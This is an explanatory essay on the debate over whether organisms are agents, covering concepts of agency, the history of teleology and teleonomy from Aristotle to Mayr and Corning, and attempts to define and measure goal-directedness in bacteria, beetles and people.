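# Are Organisms Agents? The Debate in Evolutionary Biology

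## What it means to call an organism an agent

In the broadest sense, an agent is something that acts. Biologists and philosophers of biology disagree about whether organisms are agents. Some hold that hares, oaks and bacteria literally pursue goals, and so help to direct their own evolution. Others hold that such talk is at best shorthand for mechanisms that natural selection has shaped. The dispute is partly about evidence and partly about what "agent" means. In Big Biology's *Does a porpoise have a purpose?*, a 2024 podcast interview, the philosopher Samir Okasha remarked that "agent" is unlikely to appear in the index of any biology textbook, so people who want to use the term in biology need to explain what they mean by it.

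### One hare, two descriptions

A fox breaks cover and a hare runs. One description is that the hare is trying to escape. It has seen the fox, it wants to reach the thicket, and it swerves left because the fox is on its right. The same event can also be described without saying that the hare is trying to do anything. A dark shape grows on the hare's retina, certain nerve cells fire faster, and circuits in the midbrain make its legs move. Hares have these circuits because predators caught more of the ancestors that lacked them.

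Neuroscientists have traced some of this machinery, mostly in animals other than hares. *Cognitive Control of Escape Behaviour* (Evans, Stempel and colleagues, 2019) describes how, in mice, the retina feeds the superior colliculus, a midbrain region that detects threats and connects directly to the area that starts the flight. The machinery is flexible. Field studies suggest that animals flee only when the danger of staying outweighs what they would lose by leaving, such as food. Hungry crayfish flip their tails to escape less often than fed ones. An animal that finds a new shelter soon redirects its flight there, and one that knows of no reachable shelter tends to freeze. Flexibility alone is therefore no reason to prefer describing an animal as trying to escape, since a mechanism can be flexible too.

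The two descriptions often answer different questions. Biologists distinguish proximate explanations of what inside an animal produces a behaviour now from ultimate explanations of why the behaviour evolved. The midbrain circuit is part of the proximate explanation and the long history of predation is part of the ultimate one, and both can be true. "Trying to escape" might be a loose name for either.

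Calling an organism an agent might also mean something more. Quanta Magazine's essay *Is Life Just Different?* describes the hare as really trying to get away, not merely looking as if it were. According to this argument, genes may make a hare cautious, but no gene determines whether it darts left or right, and the hare did not have the goal of escaping before the fox appeared. James DiFrisco, a philosopher and theoretical biologist at the Francis Crick Institute in London, told the magazine that talk of an organism's decisions is only shorthand for a mechanism that can handle context and conflicting signals. The two sides can agree about every movement the hare makes and still disagree about whether it is literally trying to escape.

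### The evolutionary terms

Both sides share a vocabulary. A gene is a stretch of inherited DNA that affects an organism's traits. An organism's genotype is its set of hereditary constituents, and its phenotype is its set of characteristics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Genotype/Phenotype Distinction*, these characteristics include patterns of movement as well as size and shape, so a hare's running from foxes is as much a part of its phenotype as its long ears. Wilhelm Johannsen introduced the distinction in 1909, though in a rather different sense from today's.

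Most snowshoe hares, a North American species, turn white for the winter, but some in the mild Pacific Northwest stay brown. Harris, Irwin and colleagues (2019), in *The population genetics of crypsis in vertebrates*, report that variation in one pigment gene, *Agouti*, matches winter coat colour perfectly. Coat colour affects survival. Kumar, Zimova and colleagues (2020), in *Snow-mediated plasticity does not prevent camouflage mismatch*, estimate that standing out against the ground reduces a hare's weekly survival by 7 to 12 per cent. Survival and reproduction make up fitness. Fitter inherited variants tend to become more common, a process called natural selection. An adaptation is a trait that exists because it helped ancestors survive or reproduce.

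Real populations don't fit the definitions neatly. In *Does coat colour influence survival?*, Oli, Kenney and colleagues (2023) analysed 43 years of records on 4,494 hares from the Yukon. Hares with whiter coats in autumn survived the winter better, but coat colour in spring had no discernible effect on summer survival.

In the 1930s and 1940s, biologists combined Darwin's account of selection with Mendel's account of heredity in one mathematical framework, the Modern Synthesis. Standard evolutionary theory grew out of this framework and has always allowed for organisms that respond to their surroundings. Phenotypic plasticity is the capacity of one genotype to produce different traits in different environments. For example, Kumar and colleagues found that hares at one Montana site began to turn brown 20 days earlier in 2013, when the snow melted early, than in 2014. A genotype's norm of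 reaction is the full range of phenotypes it can produce across environments. *Richard Woltereck's Concept of Reaktionsnorm* recounts that Woltereck drew this concept from work on water fleas in 1909.

A norm of reaction can be steep for one trait and flat for another. *Seasonal Coat Colour Moult and Mismatch in Ezo Mountain Hares* (Chaudhary, Morimoto and colleagues, 2026) compared a year of early snowmelt with a year of late snowmelt on the Japanese island of Hokkaido. The spring moult began eight days sooner in the early year, while the autumn moult began on 3 November in both. This pattern fits phenotypic plasticity in spring and little of it in autumn, but individual hares could not be identified in the camera-trap images, so the study cannot show that any hare adjusted its timing.

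### Two claims that come apart

Okasha separates two claims that people tend to conflate when they call organisms agents. The organisms-are-agents thesis is that organisms really have some or all of the attributes of agency. The organism-as-agent heuristic is that treating organisms as if they were agents is useful for explaining evolved traits. Treating them this way could be useful even if the thesis were false.

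A biologist might say that a worker honeybee eats other workers' eggs because she wants the queen's offspring to survive instead. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, defends this way of talking but denies that it is literally true. The bee "does not really want anything", he writes, because her nervous system is too simple, her behaviour is too rigid, and hormones drive it. Saying what she "wants" is a way of describing the evolutionary function of egg-eating. Wilson's *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, a review of Okasha's 2018 book of that name, uses a more extreme example, the spines of a cactus. One can treat them as the plant's strategy against browsing animals without crediting it with any psychology.

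Biologists could say that egg-eating and spines have functions, so they need a reason to speak as if organisms want things. Okasha's reason is that we attribute functions to single traits but wants to whole organisms. Saying what a bee wants therefore implies that her traits work towards one end. When they do, the statement conveys something that a list of functions leaves out.

The thesis can also hold where the heuristic does not apply. If chemists assembled a hare from raw materials, exactly like a wild one, it would have no ancestors and therefore no adaptations, so the heuristic would have no evolutionary history to explain. The hare would still run from a fox, and anyone who thinks wild hares are agents because of what they do would have to call this one an agent too. Okasha accepts that the thesis would still hold in such a case, because it is about what organisms do here and now.

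Defenders of the thesis that organisms are agents don't rely on attributing human motives to them. The biologist Sonia Sultan, who developed one version of the thesis with Armin Moczek and the philosopher Denis Walsh, uses "agency" to mean a physical capacity of organisms to regulate their own structure and activity in response to conditions. She told Quanta Magazine that this agency expresses "neither conscious desire nor intentionality", and she regards its existence as a testable hypothesis. In *Biological agency* (2025), DiFrisco and Richard Gawne reject the thesis as unsupported by current biology.

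### Four concepts of an agent

Whether organisms are agents depends on how strictly "agent" is defined. Okasha distinguishes four concepts of agency already used in philosophy, economics and artificial intelligence.

A minimal agent is anything that does something, as opposed to having something happen to it. The philosopher Fred Dretske gave the example of a rat, which moves its own paw when it presses a lever to get food, but not when an experimenter reaches into the cage and moves the paw. Dretske's test was whether the immediate cause of the movement lies inside the animal. Beating hearts and swimming bacteria pass this test, but species do not. Extinction happens to a species when its last member dies, even though biologists say that the species "goes" extinct.

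Computer scientists use a stricter definition, in which an intelligent agent must sense its surroundings and change its behaviour in response. A thermostat does this. A wind-up clock is a minimal agent, because its spring drives it from within, but it isn't an intelligent one, because it doesn't respond to its surroundings. Some intelligent agents can also learn or search for a route to a goal, but none of this requires a mental picture of the goal. Practically every organism meets this definition, including a plant that grows towards the light.

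A concept this broad may add nothing new. Okasha complained to Quanta Magazine that agency often seems to be just "a fancy synonym" for phenotypic or behavioural plasticity, which biologists have long recognised. The snowshoe hare's moult illustrates the problem. It responds to day length and snow, usually to the hare's benefit, so it meets the computer scientists' definition. Yet it would be odd to say that the hare is trying to turn brown, and hares don't seem to compensate when their coats fail to match the ground. Kumar and colleagues found that white hares tended to rest on bare ground even though it exposed them, and that a mismatched coat made no difference to where a hare settled. Zimova, Mills and colleagues had earlier watched nearly 200 hares and also found no sign that they changed their behaviour when their coats stood out (*Snowshoe hares display limited phenotypic plasticity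 to mismatch in seasonal camouflage*, 2014).

Economists define a rational agent by the consistency of its choices. Suppose that a butterfly, looking for somewhere to lay her eggs, picks nettle over thistle, thistle over mallow, and nettle over mallow. Her choices are transitive, and it is easy to find numbers that reproduce them:

u(nettle) = 3, u(thistle) = 2, u(mallow) = 1

She behaves as if she were maximising u, which economists call her utility. Any other numbers in the same order would do as well, and they imply nothing about what goes on in her head. Now suppose that she picks mallow over nettle and leaves her other choices as they were. The numbers would have to satisfy

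u(nettle) > u(thistle) > u(mallow) > u(nettle)

and no numbers can. This butterfly still chooses, but she is not a rational agent. Experimenters have tested rats, pigeons and insects for consistency of this kind.

The most demanding concept is the intentional agent, whose beliefs, desires and intentions cause its actions. An example is a person who looks at the sky, thinks about the walk home and goes back for an umbrella. A bacterium swimming towards oxygen is not an intentional agent. On the podcast Big Biology, Okasha compared saying that it wants oxygen to saying that a suitcase "doesn't want to close".

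Some animals are harder to classify. *Portia* spiders take long detours to reach their prey, losing sight of it on the way, and they appear to survey the ground before they set out. Experiments indicate that they follow a rule of thumb, steering by whether they can see horizontal lines, rather than planning the route. Scrub jays are better candidates for having beliefs and desires. They put off hiding food while other birds are watching and prefer hiding places out of view, and the researchers who studied them argue that only beliefs, desires and memories can explain this. Okasha thinks some non-human animals probably do act on mental representations of their goals, because they are related to humans and have similar nervous systems, but he doubts that any behavioural checklist will settle every case. The hare's flexible escape is plainly enough to make it an intelligent agent, but it does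 not show whether the hare acts on beliefs and desires.

### Matching the concepts to the claims

Okasha judges that the concept of an intelligent agent comes closest to fitting the thesis that organisms are agents. The minimal concept is too weak, the intentional concept would exclude bacteria and plants, and the economists' concept concerns choice, which is not what most defenders of the thesis care about.

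The heuristic uses the other two concepts, the intentional agent and the economists' agent. A biologist who explains why a mother rat kills her malformed young by what she "knows" and "wants" is modelling her on an intentional agent, a practice that Daniel Dennett defended as the intentional stance. A theorist who treats an organism as choosing whichever phenotype maximises its fitness is borrowing the economists' agent, with fitness in place of utility. The philosopher Moss (2024) doubts that these are really different, because an intentional agent whose beliefs and desires are only "as if", and whose desire is always for fitness, looks much like a fitness maximiser. This doubt has some merit, since economists' models of choice under uncertainty can represent what the rat "knows" as probabilities, although a bare ranking of options cannot. The two versions of the heuristic may therefore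 differ more in wording than in content.

A harder problem for the thesis is that many of its defenders want agency to mark what is distinctive about organisms, and the intelligent-agent concept cannot do that. Single cells inside a body, the vertebrate immune system and thermostats also qualify as intelligent agents. Okasha concludes that none of the four concepts is sufficient, because none captures autonomy, which is roughly the way an organism's parts and processes produce and maintain one another.

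Moss thinks this reasoning is circular, because defining agency as whatever sets organisms apart settles in advance which things are agents. That is a fair objection to anyone who rejects a concept of agency merely because immune systems satisfy it. But it doesn't answer Okasha, who is holding defenders of the thesis to two demands of their own, that the concept be recognisably one of agency and that it single out organisms. Defenders could drop the second demand, as the biologists who host Big Biology are inclined to do. They are content to say that networks of genes make decisions. On that view organisms are agents, but their agency gives biologists no reason to treat them differently from the cells they are made of.

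## Teleonomy and the removal of purpose from evolutionary biology

The debate over whether organisms are agents continues an older one about whether living things have purposes. Philosophers call that subject teleology, from the Greek *telos* (goal) and *logos* (account). The word can mean explaining why something exists or happens by citing its goal or purpose, as in "Hares have long ears in order to hear foxes." It can also mean goal-directed behaviour itself, however that behaviour is explained, as when a hare keeps heading for the thicket whichever way the fox turns. By the middle of the twentieth century, many biologists distrusted explanations by purpose but still needed to describe goal-directed behaviour, and in 1958 the biologist Colin Pittendrigh proposed the word "teleonomy" for it.

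### Purposes from outside and from inside

Dresow and Love (2023), in *Teleonomy*, trace the two main traditions of teleological thinking to Plato and Aristotle. In Plato's *Timaeus*, a divine craftsman, the Demiurge, finds the world in disorder and arranges it for the best. The purpose of an eye is the craftsman's purpose, much as the purpose of a hammer is the toolmaker's. Historians call this external teleology. Aristotle's teleology is internal and needs no craftsman. He held that each kind of animal has the parts it has because they meet the needs of its way of life, so the purpose of an eye depends on what is good for the animal.

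Both traditions survived the Scientific Revolution. Robert Boyle detested Aristotle's philosophy and believed that the universe was a machine, but one that God had built for his own ends. William Paley's *Natural Theology* (1802) likewise argued that organisms, like watches, are too well contrived to have had no designer. Internal teleology lived on in anatomy and medicine, where it could be productive. The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr recalls in *The Idea of Teleology* (1992) that William Harvey, when asked what had led him to the circulation of the blood, answered that he had wondered why there were valves in the veins.

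### Darwin's ambiguous legacy

Natural selection could produce the appearance of design without a designer. T. H. Huxley was convinced when he first read the *Origin of Species* that teleology, as commonly understood, had received its "deathblow". The American botanist Asa Gray drew nearly the opposite conclusion. In 1874 he wrote that Darwin had done natural science a great service by "bringing it back to Teleology", so that morphology, the study of organisms' form, was now joined with teleology instead of opposed to it. Darwin replied that this remark especially pleased him.

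Scholars still disagree about how to interpret that reply. The biologist Michael Ghiselin took Darwin's talk of purposes to be metaphor. Mayr thought that Darwin gave up teleology soon after he adopted natural selection and was merely careless in some of his letters. Dresow and Love side with the historian James Lennox, who counts Darwin as a teleologist because he explained why organisms have certain traits by pointing to what those traits are useful for. Much of this disagreement is about what "teleology" means. Darwin rejected a designer and any overall goal for evolution, but he kept asking what a structure was good for and treated the answer as part of the reason it existed.

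Many of Darwin's successors accepted evolution but doubted natural selection. Some preferred orthogenesis, the theory that an inner drive pushes lineages in a set direction. Others were vitalists, who held that physics and chemistry could never fully account for living things. The embryologist Hans Driesch attributed embryos' development towards their adult form to a principle he called entelechy, and the philosopher Henri Bergson attributed evolution to an *élan vital*, or vital impulse. In *Cause and Effect in Biology*, Mayr (1961) objected that such theories only replaced one unknown with another, since naming the missing factor does not explain anything.

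The evidence did not support orthogenesis. George Gaylord Simpson, Bernhard Rensch and Julian Huxley showed that the perfectly straight evolutionary series its supporters described were not in the fossil record, and nobody could find a genetic mechanism that would have produced them. Vitalism also lost its supporters, and because vitalists had treated living things as purposive in themselves, its decline discredited Aristotle's internal teleology too. Even the study of adaptation became slightly disreputable, and Pittendrigh thought its standing was lowest about fifty years after the *Origin*.

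### One word, four definitions

Pittendrigh was responding to biologists who were careful to say that a turtle came ashore and laid its eggs, not that it came ashore to lay them. He thought this caution was mistaken, because they could describe a process as directed towards an end without claiming that the end produces it. He proposed calling all end-directed systems "teleonomic", so that recognising goal-directedness would not seem to commit biologists to "Aristotelian teleology as an efficient causal principle". An efficient cause is whatever produces a change, such as the push that moves a cart. Aristotle distinguished purposes from efficient causes, so Pittendrigh was distancing himself from a view that Aristotle did not hold.

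The word "teleonomy" was not entirely new either. Hennig (2011), in *Teleonomy*, found it in the work of the psychologist Floyd Allport, who in 1937 recommended describing people "teleonomically", by what they habitually seem to be trying to do. Allport wanted to avoid positing an inner trait, such as aggressiveness, that makes a person act.

Three biologists took up Pittendrigh's term, and each changed it. In 1961 Mayr restricted it to systems that operate "on the basis of a program, a code of information", complaining that Pittendrigh had defined it only by what it was not committed to. In 1974 he narrowed it again, from systems to processes and behaviour. George C. Williams, in *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966), used "teleonomy" as the name of a science, the study of what traits are for. The molecular biologist Jacques Monod, in *Chance and Necessity* (1970), made it a defining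 property of life. He wrote that living things are objects "endowed with a purpose or project", and that their project is to pass on to the next generation the information characteristic of their species. In his view, anything that contributes to this, including the play of young mammals, has teleonomic value.

These definitions differ on which traits of a hare are teleonomic. For Monod, its ears are as teleonomic as its running, since both help hares to multiply. Pittendrigh used the term about as broadly, because he regarded biological organisation itself as goal-directed. For Mayr, after 1974, the running is teleonomic but the ears are not, because a structure that merely exists is not directed towards a goal. He complained that Monod had made teleonomy indistinguishable from adaptation. Williams used the word for a field of study, so it would describe neither the ears nor the running.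 Pittendrigh and Mayr agreed that evolution itself is not teleonomic, Pittendrigh because populations lack the goal-directed organisation of individuals, and Mayr because no program guides a lineage towards a goal.

Hennig identifies a deeper conflict between Pittendrigh, who wanted a word for goal-directedness whatever its cause, and Mayr, who included one particular cause, the program, in the definition. If biologists discovered that no program controls bird migration, it would still be teleonomic on Pittendrigh's definition and they would have to look for another explanation, whereas on Mayr's it would never have been teleonomic, even though the birds' behavior had not changed. Hennig adds that things with different causes can still be of the same kind. For example, a real heart and an artificial one have the same function, though they have it for different reasons.

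### Testing Mayr's criterion

Mayr's definition is the most precise of the four, so it is the easiest to test. His example was a warbler that spent the summer at his place in New Hampshire and left on the night of 25 August. For Mayr, the proximate causes of its departure were that the days had shortened past a certain point and that a cold air mass with northerly winds had arrived that day. The ultimate causes were that an insect-eater would starve in a New Hampshire winter and that the warbler's species had evolved a genetic constitution that makes it respond to such cues. A screech owl nesting beside it lacked that constitution and stayed.

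The warbler passes the test because, according to Mayr, its DNA directed the development of a nervous system that starts the flight when the cues arrive. Such a program is material and exists before the behaviour it controls. It is already in the bird in August, so the warbler's later arrival in the south does not have to cause the flight.

Mayr called a program open if experience fills in part of its instructions. A newly hatched goose, for example, follows the first suitable moving object it meets. A young cowbird, by contrast, seeks out other cowbirds without ever having seen one, even when sparrows or warblers have reared it. Mayr also came to recognise programs outside the genome. He argued that when a turkey displays to a hen, a program in its nervous system, which its genes helped to build, directly controls the display.

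Mayr's concept of teleonomy is meant to exclude processes like the fall of a stone, which he called "teleomatic" because the stone reaches the ground only through gravity. The philosopher Eve-Marie Engels objected that a stone's fall is as predictable as any programmed behaviour, so the stone might as well be programmed to fall. Mayr answered that predictability isn't the criterion. He argued that if a falling stone killed someone in the mountains, nobody would say it was programmed to kill, and that gravity acts on all stones alike, while a program contains specific instructions.

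Mayr wrote in 1961 that an individual's purposive action, so far as it depends on the genetic code, is "no more nor less purposive" than that of a computer programmed to respond to various inputs. This is a large concession for anyone who wants goal-directedness to be special to life, and Mayr later abandoned it. In 1974 he still suggested extending the term "teleonomic" to human artefacts that someone has fixed to achieve a wanted result, such as loaded dice. By 1992 critics had changed his mind, and he declared artefacts to be "only analogs".

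Mayr was right to give up the example of loaded dice. A loaded die falls under gravity like a stone, and it favours the six because there is extra weight on the opposite side. A die accidentally moulded lopsided would behave the same way. The two differ only in their history, since a cheat weighted one of them on purpose. But Mayr did not want history to matter. In the revised version of his 1974 essay, which Junger (1993) excerpts at length in *A Selection of Passages from Ernst Mayr*, he said it was "quite immaterial" whether a program arose by gradual selection, by a lucky mutation or by learning. On that view, if the loaded die counts as having a program, the lopsided one must too.

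Mayr retreated further than he needed to in order to exclude the dice. They fail because they contain no program, whereas a computer, which is also an artefact, does contain one. In the same 1992 essay, Mayr asserted a "strict equivalence" between the programs of information theorists and those of biologists, and repeated that a program's origin is irrelevant to its definition. On those terms, he had no grounds for treating the computer as a mere analogue of the bird.

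Mayr defined a program as coded or prearranged information that controls a process and leads it towards a goal. This creates another difficulty. A process is teleonomic if it owes its goal-directedness to a program, so one must already be able to recognise a goal before applying the test. Hennig remarks that the definition includes little else about programs. Mayr also conceded that biologists inferred the program from the behaviour because they knew too little about its molecular basis. In practice, the warbler passes the test because it behaves as if it had a goal. Dresow and Love, citing Armin Moczek, one of the biologists behind the agential perspective, judge that it no longer seems possible to use genetic programs to distinguish goal-directed processes from others.

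Mayr had turned to programs partly to keep human psychology out of biology. Vitale (2021), in *The Teleological Program*, doubts that he succeeded. Mayr acknowledged a debt to the founders of cybernetics, the study of self-regulating machines and organisms, who had based their concept of purpose on people's awareness of their own voluntary action. Vitale argues that Mayr risked bringing intention back in by analogy when he extended goal-directed "behaviour" to the growth of embryos. This is a reason for caution about the concept's origins, but it does not prove that the concept still depends on them. Mayr himself kept a separate category for deliberate planning, and in a recorded interview he gave the example of a pride of lions that splits in two to surround its prey.

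### How selection explains by purpose

In the 1970s philosophers reconsidered the assumption that had made a new word seem necessary, namely that explanation by purpose is unscientific. Larry Wright gave the simplest analysis. A teleological explanation, he proposed, has the form

X exists because it does Z.

Natural selection shows how such a statement can be true, even though it at first looks like backward causation, since a thing has to exist before it can do anything. For example, X could be the white winter coat of snowshoe hares, and Z could be hiding them on snow.

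1. Suppose that in some ancestral population a few hares inherited a tendency to turn white in winter and the rest stayed brown.
2. The white coats hid the hares that had them, so more of those hares lived to breed.
3. Their young inherited the tendency, and over many generations white coats became common.
4. A hare born this year turns white because its ancestors' white coats hid them.

"It" in Wright's formula refers to a type of trait. Earlier coats, through what they did, caused the present coat to exist, so every cause comes before its effect. The explanation is still teleological, because it accounts for the coat by citing what coats like it do. Dresow and Love describe explanations by selection as causal, historical and teleological at once.

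A trait's selected-effect function is the past effect for which selection favoured it. This separates what a trait is for from the other things it does. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but animals have hearts because hearts pumped blood, so only pumping is the function. Similarly, a white coat makes a hare conspicuous on bare ground, but hares are not white for that reason.

Wright's analysis also undermines a distinction that Mayr drew in 1961. Mayr wrote that when evolutionary biologists ask why a feature exists, they mean the historical question "how come?" and not "what for?". But if hares have white coats because white coats hid their ancestors, that explanation answers both questions. Gray made a similar point in 1874.

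The selected-effects analysis uses the history of traits to explain why hares have the nerve circuits for escaping. It does not show that a hare has goals, or that this hare is now trying to reach the thicket. The heart of the chemists' hare would pump, but pumping would not be its selected-effect function, because the hare has no ancestors. By Mayr's criterion, however, its running would be goal-directed, since the animal would contain the same program as a wild hare and the program's origin does not matter. Someone who believes that organisms are agents because of what they do now therefore needs an account of goal-directedness, which selected effects alone cannot provide.

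### Is the word still needed?

Dresow and Love conclude that teleonomy is "an amorphous and arguably unnecessary concept". Pittendrigh's word let biologists discuss goal-directed behaviour while avoiding teleological explanation. If selection explanations are themselves a respectable kind of teleological explanation, biologists have no need to avoid it, and a word that implies otherwise may mislead them. "Teleonomy" could still be useful for distinguishing the phenomenon from its explanation, but Dresow and Love think context nearly always makes clear which one a writer means. They consider the word's vagueness a more serious fault. Biologists do not agree on which systems and activities are teleonomic, and defining the word by "goal-directedness" does not settle this, because they do not agree on what that means either.

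Hennig sees more value in it, provided that it names a way of describing things and not a kind of thing. He points out that biologists must identify a phenomenon before they can explain it, and that a description should not depend on a theory they may later abandon. He also limits description to what is already under way. A woman who swings an axe to chop wood is already chopping wood. If she is chopping it to light a fire that evening, she is not yet lighting a fire, so the fire belongs to an explanation of what she is doing and not to a description of it. Similarly, one can describe a hare as running for the thicket, but not as raising next spring's young, even if its running makes that possible.

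Hennig makes a good case for keeping description and explanation apart, though biologists can do that without a special word. The word "teleonomy" is still in use, however. Bondi and Bondi (2026), in *Foundational issues of network models in biology*, discuss Mayr's definition in connection with physiology, where the regulation of blood sugar can be discussed in both ways. One can say that the pancreas releases insulin when blood sugar rises and glucagon when it falls, or that it releases them in order to keep blood sugar steady.

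### Corning's revival

The American biologist Peter Corning has done the most to revive teleonomy, and his ambitions for it are larger than Pittendrigh's were. In 1961, Mayr accepted Julian Huxley's phrase "the apparent purposefulness of organisms" as a definition of teleonomy. In 2023, Corning and several colleagues, including the physiologist Denis Noble and the theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman, edited a book called *Evolution "On Purpose"*. In the introduction, they maintain that teleonomy is not merely apparent but a fundamental fact of life.

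Corning's main argument, which Dresow and Love examine, is against Mayr's separation of proximate causes, such as goal-directed behaviour, from ultimate causes, such as natural selection. If the separation is strict, Corning reasons, goal-directed behaviour can be a product of selection but can never influence it. Yet selection happens only because some organisms survive and reproduce better than others, partly because of how they behave in their surroundings, as when a hare escapes a predator by swerving and survives to breed. Corning concludes that proximate causes, acting in a given environment, are the underlying causes of natural selection, so teleonomy is a cause of selection as well as its product.

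Dresow and Love reply that no Darwinian would deny this, since anyone who believes in a struggle for existence accepts that what organisms do affects which of them survive. When Mayr separated two kinds of answer to questions such as why swallows fly south, he did not mean to imply that migrating makes no difference to fitness. If migration evolved by selection, selection must have acted on differences in how birds migrated. They conclude that Corning is right, but for the "uninteresting reason" that goal-directed activities contribute to fitness.

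Mayr's text supports them. In the article that made the distinction famous, he wrote that a program that produces an immediate, correct reaction to food, enemies or mates gives greater fitness than one that does not, and that a program allowing appropriate learning makes survival more likely. He was describing goal-directed behaviour as a cause of differences in survival, although Corning reads the article as excluding it.

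A more contentious claim is that organisms' activities change the course of evolution in ways that simpler models of selection do not capture. Kevin Laland and colleagues argued for this in 2011, pointing out that the evolutionary response can lag behind when organisms alter their environments. They and others have since developed the point as reciprocal causation. Dresow and Love call it a legitimate concern and think biologists still lack models that could show how much such activities matter over different timescales. They doubt that calling the activities teleonomic adds anything to calling them behaviour, phenotypic plasticity or niche construction.

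## When a system has a goal

The obvious way to tell whether a hare has the goal of reaching a thicket is to watch how it moves. If a fox blocks its path, the hare goes round, and it would have headed for the same thicket from anywhere in the field. Several scientists and philosophers have tried to define having a goal by such behaviour. They wanted a definition that would apply to hares, bacteria and machines without mentioning minds.

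### Purpose as feedback

During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow worked on an anti-aircraft predictor, a device meant to forecast where an enemy plane would be when a shell reached it. This work led to a short paper by Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), which Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, considers central to the founding of that field. They called behaviour purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal", meaning a final condition in which the object stands in a definite relation to some other object or event. A target-seeking torpedo has such a final condition, but a clock does not, even though it was built for a purpose, because its hands are not moving toward any particular position.

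They conceded that this definition was vague, and defined "teleological" behaviour more narrowly as purposeful behaviour controlled by negative feedback. In negative feedback, the gap between a system's present state and its goal determines what the system does next, so that the gap shrinks. The torpedo responds to signals that have already arrived from the ship, so nothing in the future has to act on the present. Feedback can fail when a machine overcorrects, swinging further each time and missing its target. Rosenblueth and colleagues noticed a similar failure in patients with a damaged cerebellum. When such a patient lifts a glass of water, the hand swings more and more widely as it nears the mouth.

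"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" lists a snake's strike at a frog as purposeful but not teleological, because the strike is too fast for the snake's eyes to correct it. Yet the paper also says that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback. The snake seems to have the goal of hitting the frog whether or not it can adjust its aim. Feedback therefore seems to be one good way to reach a goal, but not what having a goal consists of.

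### Persistence and plasticity

Gerd Sommerhoff, in *Analytical Biology* (1950), sought an account of goal-directedness that would apply to people, to organisms incapable of intentions and to machines. The philosopher of science Ernest Nagel developed Sommerhoff's approach in 1961 and again in lectures in 1977. For Nagel, goal-directed systems have two properties, persistence and plasticity. Persistence means that the system keeps to its goal despite disturbances, within limits, by making adjustments that compensate for them. Plasticity means that it can reach the goal by different routes and from different starting points. Plasticity in this sense is almost the reverse of phenotypic plasticity, in which one genotype leads to different results.

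A thermostat set to 20 degrees can control both a heater and a cooler. If the room is at 16 degrees, the heater runs until the room reaches 20. If the room is at 25, the cooler runs instead. The system reaches the same state from two starting points by two routes, which is plasticity. If someone then opens a window on a cold day, the temperature drops and the heater comes on again, which is persistence. With every window open in a hard frost, the heater may run continuously and still not reach 20 degrees, but Nagel required persistence only within limits.

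A dung beetle also shows persistence and plasticity. Once it has a ball of dung, it has to get away from the pile, where other beetles might steal the ball. Babcock and McShea, in *Agency as Internal Control*, cite observations that a beetle holds its course over stones, through grass and across an experimenter's hand, which shows persistence. It also gets away from the pile wherever it starts, which shows plasticity. Unlike the thermostat's goal, the beetle's is a whole region, anywhere far enough from the pile.

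Nagel used the two marks to argue against Mayr's view that a process is goal-directed if a program controls it. His counterexample was the knee-jerk reflex, as Suppes (2012) recounts in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures*. The reflex may well be programmed, but it lacks persistence, because if somebody holds the leg down, the body does not compensate by kicking another way.

### Measuring the two marks

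For decades philosophers argued about these marks without measuring them. Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, gave each a formula. Persistence is

P = (G/N − R) / (1 − R)

where N is the number of moves a thing makes, G is the number that bring it closer to the goal, and R is the proportion that would do so by chance. Aimless movement scores 0, and movement that always goes towards the goal scores 1. Plasticity is

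Q = 1/S

where S is the slope of a line relating the length of the path to the starting distance. If starting a metre further away adds a metre to the path, Q is 1, and if it adds two metres, Q is 0.5. This departs from Nagel, who asked whether a system could reach its goal from many starting points. Lee and McShea point out that, in the one- and two-dimensional spaces they consider, even a random walker gets there eventually if nothing stops it, so they measured how directly it gets there.

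They first applied the formulas to recordings of the bacterium *Escherichia coli* in a narrow channel, with a chemical attractant that grew steadily more concentrated towards one end. The bacteria swim in straight runs broken by random tumbles, and their runs are longer when the concentration is rising. Lee and McShea divided the channel into bands and noted each bacterium's position every half second. In one band, 13,748 of 26,303 moves went up the gradient, or 52.3 per cent. Chance alone would give 50 per cent, so

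P = (0.523 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) ≈ 0.045

Most of the other bands gave similar values, around 0.04. To measure plasticity, they drew an arbitrary finishing line across the channel and looked at the bacteria that reached it. The slope was 1.401, which gives a plasticity of 0.714. With the line further up the gradient, plasticity fell to 0.502.

The other subject was a person who slid one finger over a metal plate to find a hidden heat source. The finger moved one step at a time along the lines of a grid, and the person repeated the search 40 times. Persistence ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 at the distances with enough data. It was highest within about ten centimetres of the source, where the person could usually feel the heat. Plasticity was only 0.176.

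These figures do not show that bacteria are more plastic than people, and Lee and McShea warn against comparing such different set-ups. Beyond about ten centimetres, the person was mostly searching blind. Having to move along grid lines also lowered the score. A source three squares across and four squares up is five units away in a straight line but seven steps away along the lines, so even a perfect searcher would have scored below 1.

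Lee and McShea conclude that goal-directedness comes in degrees and that persistence and plasticity are partly independent. The first conclusion is well supported, because the same person's persistence changed with distance from the heat. The second is weaker, because it rests on a thought experiment and on comparing the bacteria with the person, which they advise against.

The formulas also cover fewer cases than the idea behind them. They do not work for flight from something, so they could measure a hare's escape only as an approach to the thicket, and only if the observer had already decided that the thicket was the goal. Lee and McShea acknowledge that an observer has to know where the goal is, and that a score alone cannot show whether a system is goal-directed.

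### Guidance from outside

Persistence and plasticity describe what goal-directed systems do. Babcock and McShea propose field theory to explain how these systems do it. They argue that something larger, which they call a field, surrounds the system and directs it. For a bacterium, the field is the chemical gradient, and for a cell in an embryo, it is a gradient of substances spread across many cells.

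For the dung beetle, the field is the pattern of polarised light in the sky. Babcock and McShea argue that the beetle's internal machinery, though necessary, could not guide it alone. A built-in map would mislead the beetle wherever the ground differed from it, and a built-in sequence of footsteps would fail if the beetle stumbled. The sky is overhead wherever the beetle goes. When experimenters fitted beetles with small shields that blocked their view of the sky, the beetles could no longer find their way from the pile.

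That experiment shows that the beetle needs the sky, but not that the sky supplies the goal. The light looks the same above the pile as it does a metre away, so the beetle can use it to keep to a straight line but not to locate the pile. Whether that line leads away from the pile depends on where the beetle started and which heading it took. A chemical gradient also gives the direction of the goal, because the concentration rises towards the food.

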